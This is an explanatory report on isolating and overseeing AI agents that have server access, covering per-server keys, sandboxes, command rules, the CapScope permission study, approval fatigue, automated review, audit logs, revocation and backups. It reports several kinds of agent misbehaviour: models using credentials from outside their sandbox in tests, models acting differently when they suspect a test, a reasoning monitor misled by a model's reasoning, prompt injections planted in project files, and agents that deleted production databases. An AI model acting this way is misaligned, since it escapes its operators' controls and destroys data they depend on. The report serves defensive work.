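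Suppose each server accepts a different key, and a separate machine stores the keys and releases one at a time. The agent's machine can then log in to at most one server at a time, so a fault on the agent's machine reaches only that server, provided the server has no keys to the others. If the servers were in groups of five that could log in to each other to copy files, a fault would reach all five servers in a group.

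Booking servers also need the password for the customer database. An agent with a general shell on any of these servers could probably find that password and use it, even though the database isn't a machine the agent logs in to.

| Access from the agent's machine | Servers within reach at one time | Customer database within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| One shared key, general shell | 20 | Yes |
| A key per server, released one at a time, general shell | 1 | Yes |
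| A key per server, released one at a time, restart script only | 1 (restart only) | No |

Separate keys protect the other 19 servers but not resources that all the servers share, such as the database. To protect the database, the company has to restrict what the agent can do after it logs in, or store its password where the agent's account can't read it.

The company also has to withdraw each key before releasing the next. Otherwise the agent's machine may keep a copy of every key it has used, and once the agent has worked on all 20 servers, it could again access all of them. Withdrawing access is easier with short-lived certificates than with permanent keys.

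The length of time a key is available also matters. A shared key that is always on the agent's machine exposes 20 servers for 24 hours, or 480 server-hours a day. If the agent works on a server 12 times a day and has that server's key for five minutes each time, the exposure is one server-hour a day. This comparison applies to faults that happen at random moments, but an intruder who stays on the agent's machine could request one key after another and reach all 20 servers in 100 minutes. The company can make this harder by releasing a server's key only when a separate monitoring system detects that the server has stopped responding.

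The machine that stores the keys can still reach all 20 servers.

### Who has to provide the isolation

Several companies may be involved in running one agent, and whoever controls the product it runs in should be responsible for isolating it. If a model company sells a finished agent and runs it on its own servers, the model company has to isolate it. If a business installs an open-source agent on its own machines, the business and any cloud company it uses have to isolate the agent, because the developer can't control what else those machines hold or which networks they can reach.

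The developer should design the agent to have only the permissions its current task needs and to require explicit approval to exceed them. The business using the agent should not give it administrator access to the host. The cloud company should offer environments where customers can restrict file access and network connections.

Shared responsibility can leave gaps, as it did between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic now says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Other companies could copy this by naming one party that must test the isolation, even if another party built it.

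### Whether better behaviour can replace separation

Newer models seem much less likely to go beyond their sandboxes. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports for Help Net Security on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. If models keep improving like this, companies might reasonably ask whether they still need so much separation.

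A rate of 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32. An agent in ordinary work would probably do this less often, because most tasks don't involve a weakened sandbox. But the rate depends heavily on the situation. When Anthropic simulated one of its July incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, so they might have behaved better in a real one.

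Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it regarded a situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit is a reason not to expect the 3.1% figure from the sandbox tests to hold in production, but it doesn't show that the figure is too low, because it was separate from those tests.

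The 20 servers can show how behaviour and separation combine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent misuses credentials on its machine at the rates from the sandbox tests, and that each misuse damages every server within reach. The average number of damaged servers per scenario would be:

| Model | Shared key, 20 servers in reach | One key at a time, 1 server in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (39%) | 7.8 | 0.39 |
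| Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) | 0.62 | 0.031 |

In this example, the worse model with separate keys does less damage on average than the better model with a shared key. The worst case also differs. The better model with a shared key damages no servers in most scenarios but all 20 in a few, while neither model can damage more than one at a time with separate keys.

If separation fails, the model's behaviour may be the only protection left. In one of the July incidents, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when Anthropic reran parts of that incident, the model usually continued, so the first outcome may have been luck. McKerchar recommends fixed controls wherever possible, with the model's restraint as an additional defence.

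Those two defences are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Anthropic found in testing that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A blocked network connection stays blocked regardless of the model's reasoning.

Better behaviour can still justify relaxing some limits. A company might let a careful agent read more public websites, or keep a sandbox for a week instead of an hour, because these restrictions get in the way of useful work. Storing production keys on the agent's machine has much less benefit, since the agent can restart a server just as well through a broker.

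## Checking commands and asking for approval

Some jobs need a shell, such as finding out why a booking service keeps hanging. Running the agent on a separate machine and restricting its network access limit what its commands can reach. The harness can also check each command before deciding whether to run it, refuse it or ask a person for approval.

### Lists of forbidden and allowed commands

Harnesses usually start by comparing the command with a list of rules. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a rule can deny a command, allow it or make the harness ask the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. A user who denies every command starting with `aws`, a program for managing Amazon's cloud services, can't then make an exception for one harmless `aws` command. OpenAI's *Rules* describes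 a similar system for Codex, which applies the strictest matching rule. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) also gives prohibitions priority, and adds that files written by other people, such as a shared project's settings, should never quietly give an agent more power.

Both products split a line that joins several simple commands and check each part. If a script is too complicated to split safely, Codex checks it as a single command, so permission for one part doesn't cover the rest.

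A list of forbidden commands permits everything that isn't on it. It can catch common mistakes, but many different commands have the same effect, so nobody can complete the list. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, part of the cause was a filter that judged a command's text instead of its effect. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong or could have, so they don't show how often filters work. Anthropic's documentation also warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

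A list of allowed commands is safer because the harness refuses or asks about everything else. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes some of OpenAI's own rules. One allows the `get`, `describe` and `logs` subcommands of `kubectl`, a program for managing groups of containers. These subcommands only read information. The rule doesn't allow `kubectl` as a whole, which can also delete things. The booking company could write similar rules for reading logs and checking whether the service is running.

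In practice, people write much broader rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands; 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any use of a language interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. Cursor saw this too, and its *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company built a sandbox instead of writing ever more detailed lists.

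### Why a program's name does not settle its effects

Gomes and McPeak point out in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that `python script.py` may be safe or dangerous, depending on what the file contains. Test commands run the project's own code, so allowing one also allows any code the agent or a stranger has just added to the project.

A harness can't solve this by reading commands more carefully. NVIDIA explains that a harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't see the other programs the command launches. A sandbox restricts all of these programs, however they start. NVIDIA expects a good sandbox to make command lists largely redundant, though a list may still help if the sandbox is badly configured.

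Another approach is to check effects instead of commands. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS, which sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them and prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files. They gave agents 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. But YoloFS covers only files, so it can't set aside an email or a request to another company's server.

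### CapScope

Command lists usually apply to a whole session, although different steps of a task need different permissions. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, present CapScope, a check in the harness that gives each part of a task its own permissions. It is meant for agents that delegate work to sub-agents, and it works in three steps:

1. Before the agent reads any project files, a language model receives the user's request and the names of the files. It predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary software validates the prediction and fixes it as a ceiling for the task.
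2. When the main agent delegates a subtask, the sub-agent receives only the permissions for that subtask, and never more than the ceiling allows.
3. Before each tool call, the harness compares the call with the permissions of the sub-agent making it. It stores these permissions where the model cannot change them.

Formally, a permission is a pair (*e*, *φ*). Here *e* is an effect (reading, writing or executing) and *φ* is a test of the call's arguments, such as whether a file is in the folder `src`. A call to tool *t* with arguments *a* runs only if the sub-agent has a permission for which *e* is the effect of *t* and *φ*(*a*) is true. If the main agent requests a set of permissions *C* for a sub-agent, and the ceiling is *D*, the sub-agent receives

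{*c* ∈ *C* : some permission in *D* covers everything that *c* covers}.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix failing login tests. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. An attacker has planted instructions in the test output to change the key that signs login tokens. The sub-agent running the tests may try to follow them, but it has no permission to write files, so the harness blocks the change. The sub-agent that edits code can still write files and finish the repair.

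Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted instructions in five places: the project's README file, a file of instructions for agents, a skill file (a reusable set of instructions), a comment in the source code, and the test output. The instructions were to run a utility in the project or write to a project file, which could have been normal maintenance but was unnecessary for the repair. They compared CapScope with three other arrangements and ran every combination of arrangement, project, and place three times, for a total of 300 runs. All used one model, Qwen3.5-Flash.

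| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repair succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One list written for the task, shared by all sub-agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it prohibited familiar dangers, such as opening files that contain secrets, while the injected actions looked like ordinary project work. The list written for each task helped somewhat. But the repair required writing source code, and every sub-agent shared the same list, so the sub-agent that read the planted text could write source code too.

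CapScope did not depend on the model recognising an attack. The model proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness let it through in only 3. In all three, the injection came from the file of instructions for agents. If the runs were independent, 3 out of 75 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 11%, but the uncertainty is larger because the runs reused the same five projects.

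CapScope completed only four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agent, a difference that could easily be chance. In two of its seven failures, the first step had left out a write permission that the repair needed. Two more repairs failed because the sub-agent running the tests found the right fix, but the fix was never passed to the sub-agent allowed to make it. In the last three, the tests passed but the run exceeded its time limit. Its runs took about twice as long on average, partly because the agent often kept requesting an action after the harness had refused it.

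Bouras and colleagues state CapScope's main limits. A sub-agent can still misuse a permission it has, for instance if the main agent gave it access to a whole folder when it needed only one file. Planted text can also influence how the main agent describes a subtask, and so which permissions it grants within the ceiling. CapScope also can't control the project code that an allowed test command runs, so a process sandbox is still necessary.

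The projects were also much simpler than most real work. On Noyan's wider range of tasks, predicting permissions from the request alone missed a permission the task needed about a fifth of the time. CapScope can ask the user to approve one extra permission when the agent gets stuck, but the researchers turned this off for the experiment.

### How people answer approval requests

Asking a person to approve commands that no rule covers works only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August, the company's figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

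Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, and during each session replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not protecting their own projects, so a developer with a real database at stake might refuse more often. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

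Some developers admit to approving agents' requests without reading them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

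Something similar happens in code review, where people have more time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Improvement in the agents probably doesn't explain the rise, because it followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date.

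A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests because the agent needs approval only to go outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer requests in internal use. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often. In OpenAI's example of its own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have required approval, so someone would still have to answer a request about once every 14 actions. The three companies measured different products and kinds of work, so the figures don't show whose sandbox is best.

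### Letting a second model decide

All three companies now offer a second model that reviews risky actions in place of the user. In OpenAI's example, the second model approved 713 of the 720 actions and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught 6 that the check had missed, so adding a tired reviewer to the automated check would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

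That comparison somewhat overstates how well the check works, because the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic also tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and that version missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not authorise overwriting its history.

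Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treats automated review as sufficient for everything. Trębacz and colleagues say that it does not guarantee security and that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

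### Which actions need a person

If attention declines with every approval request, an operator should save these requests for actions where a person's judgement could prevent serious harm. Anthropic's default rules for its automated check are a reasonable starting point. They cover destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security, running code from untrusted sources, bypassing reviews, and changing things other people depend on.

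Some actions should be impossible even with approval. NVIDIA recommends that companies forbid access to their most sensitive files in a way that no user can override, and that the ban on agents changing their own configuration be just as firm. A person who is tired or in a hurry then can't approve these by mistake. For the booking company's investigation, the rules might be:

| Action | Decision |
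|---|---|
| Read logs, run tests or edit files on the isolated copy of a server | Allow |
| Apply a fix to a production server | Ask a person |
| Send a log to the software's supplier | Ask a person |
| Delete backups, open the payroll or change the agent's own rules | Refuse |

Practitioners mostly agree with this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56.1% of respondents would never give an agent administrator rights, 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files, and 98.1% were more willing to approve read-only actions. That willingness is risky when a file contains a password, because nobody can undo a leak.

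Leaving users to write their own rules may not work well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) reports that rules written in advance by 113 participants blocked less unwanted behaviour than having either the user or a model decide on each action. The participants had mostly set their rules to "ask", and then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked.

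### Approving a command and approving an API call

Suppose the agent has found a possible fix and asks permission for one of these:

```
python3 fix_booking.py
restart_service(server="booking-07")
```

To judge the first request, the approver has to read the script and any other code it uses, and know what the account can do. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which a request gave the user too little information to decide, often because it showed a command but not its effects on files. The second request names one operation and one target, so the approver doesn't have to work out what it means, but still has to decide whether a restart is a good idea.

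The same difference affects automatic rules. Claude Code can allow a single named operation from a tool server, or let its web tool visit only certain sites. Anthropic says similar rules limiting a shell command's arguments are "fragile", and recommends a sandbox when the limit must be enforced.

An explicit target helps only if the approver recognises it. PocketOS's agent deleted a production volume that it had mistaken for a test volume, and an approval request showing only the volume's ID would probably not have revealed the mistake. A useful request would have shown the volume's name, that it belonged to production, and that deleting it would also delete the backups. The service holding the volume should supply these facts, since the agent may be wrong about them. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make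 a bad decision. A human approver can read the explanation, but should be able to check it against facts from another source.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval requests make clear whether an action can be undone. They also suggest letting users reject either a single action or a whole approach, so that the agent doesn't propose a slight variation of something the user has already ruled out.

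Many products also offer to remember an approval. NVIDIA advises against this for any action that crosses the sandbox's limits, because circumstances may have changed since the approval. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. Standing approvals are much safer for API calls than for shell commands. An agent with permanent permission to run Python can run any program it can write, whereas permission to restart `booking-07` covers one operation on one server.

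Even a clear request shows only one step, so an approver could allow 20 reasonable-looking restarts one after another. The limit of two restarts in ten minutes therefore has to apply to approved requests too.

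## Recording, revoking and recovering

Limits and approvals sometimes fail, and the booking company then has to find out what its agent did, cut off its access and repair the damage. It has to prepare for this before the agent first logs in, because it can't record commands that have already run or back up a database that no longer exists.

### What the records contain

An API service checks each call, so it can log the call's details at the same time. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes such a log for the company's code hosting service. An entry gives the action, a marker that an AI agent performed it, an identifier for the agent's session and the person who started the session. The booking company's restart service could record that the company's agent restarted `booking-07` at 14:05, and which employee had set the task.

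A shell log may contain only the text of each command. The experimental harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists each file the agent changes with its writing and editing tools. But according to the shell tool description given to the model, the harness "does NOT track which files the shell touched". The description recommends running `git status` or `git diff` afterwards. Those commands compare a project with its last saved version, so they miss changes outside the project.

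This is one research harness, but any log of command text has the same gap. The entry `python3 fix_booking.py` looks the same whether the script changed one file or deleted 10,000, and the agent may have edited the script since it ran. An administrator can have the server's operating system record every program that starts and every file that changes, but someone then has to interpret a very large log. If a key can run only one restart script, that script can write its own log entry, which is as clear as an API's.

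Records also expire. GitHub shows agents' activity for the past 180 days, and *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) notes that the audit log keeps reviews of code changes for the same period. A company that discovers a fault seven months after an agent introduced it will need its own copy of the log to find out who approved the change.

### Whose action it was

A detailed log can still name the wrong actor. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) says that if an administrator lends an agent her SSH key, the agent's actions become "indistinguishable, in every downstream log" from hers. The agent's harness may keep its own log, but if a command is missing from it, investigators can't tell whether the administrator ran the command, someone who stole the key did, or the agent did and the harness failed to log it.

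A separate account for the agent solves that problem, but doesn't show who asked the agent to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the attribution gap, where a service accepts a valid credential but nobody can trace the call to a task that a person authorised. It arises easily when one agent passes work to another and the original request gets lost. The paper cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments, and suggests that accountability may be missing from about three quarters of deployments. That estimate probably overstates the problem, since the other 72% include organisations that can trace actions in most environments but not all.

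In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a possible NIST project on these problems. Their concept paper is a draft that asks for comments, so it sets no requirements. It proposes to examine how existing standards, including OAuth, could help organisations to:

- tell agents from people
- control what each agent may do
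- link an agent to the user it acts for
- link each action to the agent that took it
- track where an agent's prompts and data came from

The project would start with agents inside companies and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources.

In the paper, NIST asked how to issue and revoke agents' keys, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. It also asked how agents could log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Intent is harder to log than actions. A service can record its own restart, but it has to rely on the agent to explain why the restart was made, and that explanation may be wrong.

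*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post that draws on them, takes a firmer position. It says agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system operating them. It also warns against running an agent under a developer's local account, because the agent can then impersonate the developer. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments, so companies have to make these arrangements without a finished NIST guide.

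### Protecting and watching the log

An agent that can write to a log can also damage it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The booking company can have each server immediately send its log entries to a separate machine. An agent with root access to a server could stop new entries, but it couldn't remove those already sent. If a server suddenly stops sending entries, that is a reason to investigate.

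The agencies want operators to monitor an agent's tool calls, the information it retrieves and any changes to its permissions, as well as its final output. They also suggest comparing the agent's reports with independent system logs, and automatically reducing its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They admit this is difficult because agents' logs are long and repetitive, and agents can act faster than people can watch. An alert would hardly have helped PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds. Monitoring is more useful against slow or repeated harm, such as a series of unnecessary restarts.

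A scoped API should trigger an alert when it refuses an agent's request. An agent with two permitted operations should rarely request a third, so a refusal suggests that the agent has misunderstood its job, is following planted instructions or needs an operation that the company forgot to permit. A shell with administrator rights refuses very few commands, so it produces few such warnings.

### Withdrawing access

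How quickly a company can cut off an agent depends on the credential.

| Credential | How to withdraw it | When new access stops |
|---|---|---|
| SSH key | Remove it from every account on every server that lists it | After the last removal |
| SSH certificate | Let it expire | At its expiry time |
| API token | Disable it at the service | Usually within seconds or minutes |

Removing a key from 20 servers is simple if all 20 are running. A server that is off for repairs will still accept the key when it returns, unless someone removes it there too. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents and their keys, refusing any not listed, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running.

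A certificate expires on its own, so the company doesn't have to remove it, and one that lasts 15 minutes will soon stop working. But the company does have to stop the system that issues certificates from giving the agent a new one.

Disabling a token takes one action in one place, but large services may need time to spread the change to all their machines. The security company Aikido found that deleted Google API keys could keep working for up to 23 minutes. Newer keys for Google's Gemini models stopped working after about one minute, and service account keys, which identify programs, after about five seconds. According to Bitdefender, Google classed the delay as intended behaviour and closed the report, saying a fix was infeasible, while Aikido argued that the shorter delays for other keys show a fix is possible. In 23 minutes, an agent could make six more restarts under the booking company's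 rate limit. Without a limit, an agent could make about 150 deletions at the speed of the one at PocketOS.

Even the five-second figure does not cover every credential. Google Cloud's *Method*, the documentation for deleting a service account key, warns that deletion does not revoke short-lived credentials already issued from that key. A program that obtained one just before the deletion can keep using it until it expires.

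Open sessions cause a similar problem, since an SSH session can outlast the key or certificate that opened it. The same is true of TLS, the encryption used for HTTPS. Dukhovni (2017) explains in *Existing connections on certification expires* that an authenticated connection continues after its certificate expires, until one side disconnects. API tokens reduce this problem because the service checks the token with every request, but a job the service has already accepted, such as a release pipeline, may still run to the end.

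To cut off an agent with a shell, an administrator should stop the harness, withdraw the credential, and then close the agent's sessions and stop any programs it left running. Closing the sessions first would let the harness log in again. The administrator should also look for scheduled jobs, accounts and keys that the agent may have added. If the agent had root, rebuilding the server is safer than searching it.

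### Which changes can be reversed

Revoking access doesn't reverse anything the agent has done. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what it takes to recover from them.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act freely |
| Restorable | Putting back the saved earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
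| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone |

A change can be undone only if someone saved the full earlier state, the agent or its user already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, a company can delete a customer's address from a public web page, but people who have already read it may still remember it.

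These classes don't measure how serious a mistake would be. Changes to a system's availability count as hard to recover, so the agent would probably have to ask before restarting one booking server, even though the other 19 would keep running. The ratings also depend on judgement. Waghmare and Sufi published draft ratings for 536 tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were higher than the drafts.

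Their small experiments show how an undo can cause new damage. In one, an agent edited a file, then a colleague did. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when both had changed the same line. In another, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. Similarly, if the booking company restores last night's database to undo an afternoon mistake, it loses every booking made since last night.

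Recovery has to come from the systems the agent changes, because operators can't expect the agent's own software to provide it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to undo outside effects, such as a payment or a deletion.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, his coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the production system behind the courses, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Fortune (2026) reported the case in March. Grigorev described it himself in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata, and gave more details in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with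 Rootly.

Grigorev managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything in that file. When Grigorev wanted to add a new website, Claude advised him to keep it separate, but he added it to the existing setup to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

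Grigorev had recently changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started creating a second copy of everything. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop. When the agent unpacked the folder, the old state file, which listed the production system, replaced the current one without Grigorev noticing.

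The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to remove the duplicates. It might have been simpler with the earlier state file, but the command used the production one and deleted the database, the network and the servers at about 11 p.m. Terraform normally shows what it will delete and waits for confirmation, but this command ran with automatic approval. Grigorev told Rootly that he had turned off the agent's permission checks, saw the command and did not stop it.

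Grigorev was calm at first because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m., but AWS had deleted the backups along with the database. Around midnight he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS's engineers found a copy that he could not see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows, and all the homework was visible again. A copy made at 2 a.m. would have lacked the 21 hours of work before the deletion, but he reports no loss.

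The deletion began with the setup mistake on the new laptop, as Fortune reports, but a credential without permission to delete the production database would have prevented the loss whichever state file the agent used. Grigorev blames himself rather than Claude, and told Rootly that the real problem was a process that let the agent reach production at all.

### Delayed deletion and backups

With delayed deletion, a service hides the deleted data but keeps it for a set period. AWS's hidden copy had this effect for Grigorev, though he didn't know it existed. A planned delay is better, such as the 48 hours Railway now applies to deletions through its API. Someone still has to notice the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a database on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening. The agent's credential must also not allow it to shorten the delay. Delayed deletion doesn't help when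 an agent overwrites data with wrong values.

Grigorev also turned on deletion protection, which blocks Terraform and AWS from deleting the database until someone switches the setting off. He acknowledges that a command can do that. The setting therefore prevents accidents, but an agent with administrator rights could switch it off to complete a deletion.

Backups have to survive both the loss of the database and misuse of the agent's credential. Grigorev now exports a copy every night to separate storage that keeps earlier versions, so deleting the database no longer deletes every backup. But he kept everything in one AWS account, where a credential with enough permissions could probably delete the exports too. He accepts this risk for a one-person project and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

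The booking company should keep its backups in a separate account, with credentials that neither the agent nor the 20 servers hold. A backup system in that account can fetch copies from production, so production needs no permission to change them. If it runs once a night, a mistake just before the next backup loses almost 24 hours of bookings. The company also has to keep copies for longer than an error might go unnoticed. If it keeps seven daily copies and discovers after ten days that the agent has been writing wrong prices, every copy contains the error.

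A backup is reliable only if someone has restored it. Each night, Grigorev's system creates a new database from the latest AWS backup, which takes 20–30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It then keeps the new database for a day as a possible replacement. Counting rows confirms that the database opens, but doesn't check whether its values are correct. The test also depends on the kind of backup that disappeared in February. Grigorev also builds a local database for experiments from the exported files, which tests the copy he would need if the AWS backups disappeared again.

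The agencies recommend rehearsing incident response and requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes critical records. They advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices for agents mature.

### An acceptance test

Before the agent starts real work, the booking company can test the whole grant on a copy of one server. The tester should use the agent's credential, from the agent's machine, for the first four steps.

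1. Restart the booking service. This should succeed.
2. Try several actions that the agent doesn't need, such as opening a shell, reading the payroll, restarting a server that isn't on the list, making a third restart within ten minutes and deleting a dummy backup. The system should refuse all of them.
3. Ask a colleague to find these attempts in the log. Each entry should name the agent, the operation, the target, the result and the person who set the task. Then try to delete an entry, which should fail.
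4. Start a long job, have an administrator withdraw the credential, and keep sending requests. Record how long it takes until the last one succeeds. If the agent has a shell, check that its session and programs have also stopped.
5. Have someone who does not use the agent's credential restore last night's backup to an isolated machine, time the restore and look up a few known bookings.

In step 2, the tester can try every operation of a small API but only a sample of the possible shell commands, so a pass is much weaker evidence with a shell. The company should fix any failure before the agent starts and repeat the test whenever it changes the credential, the network or the service.
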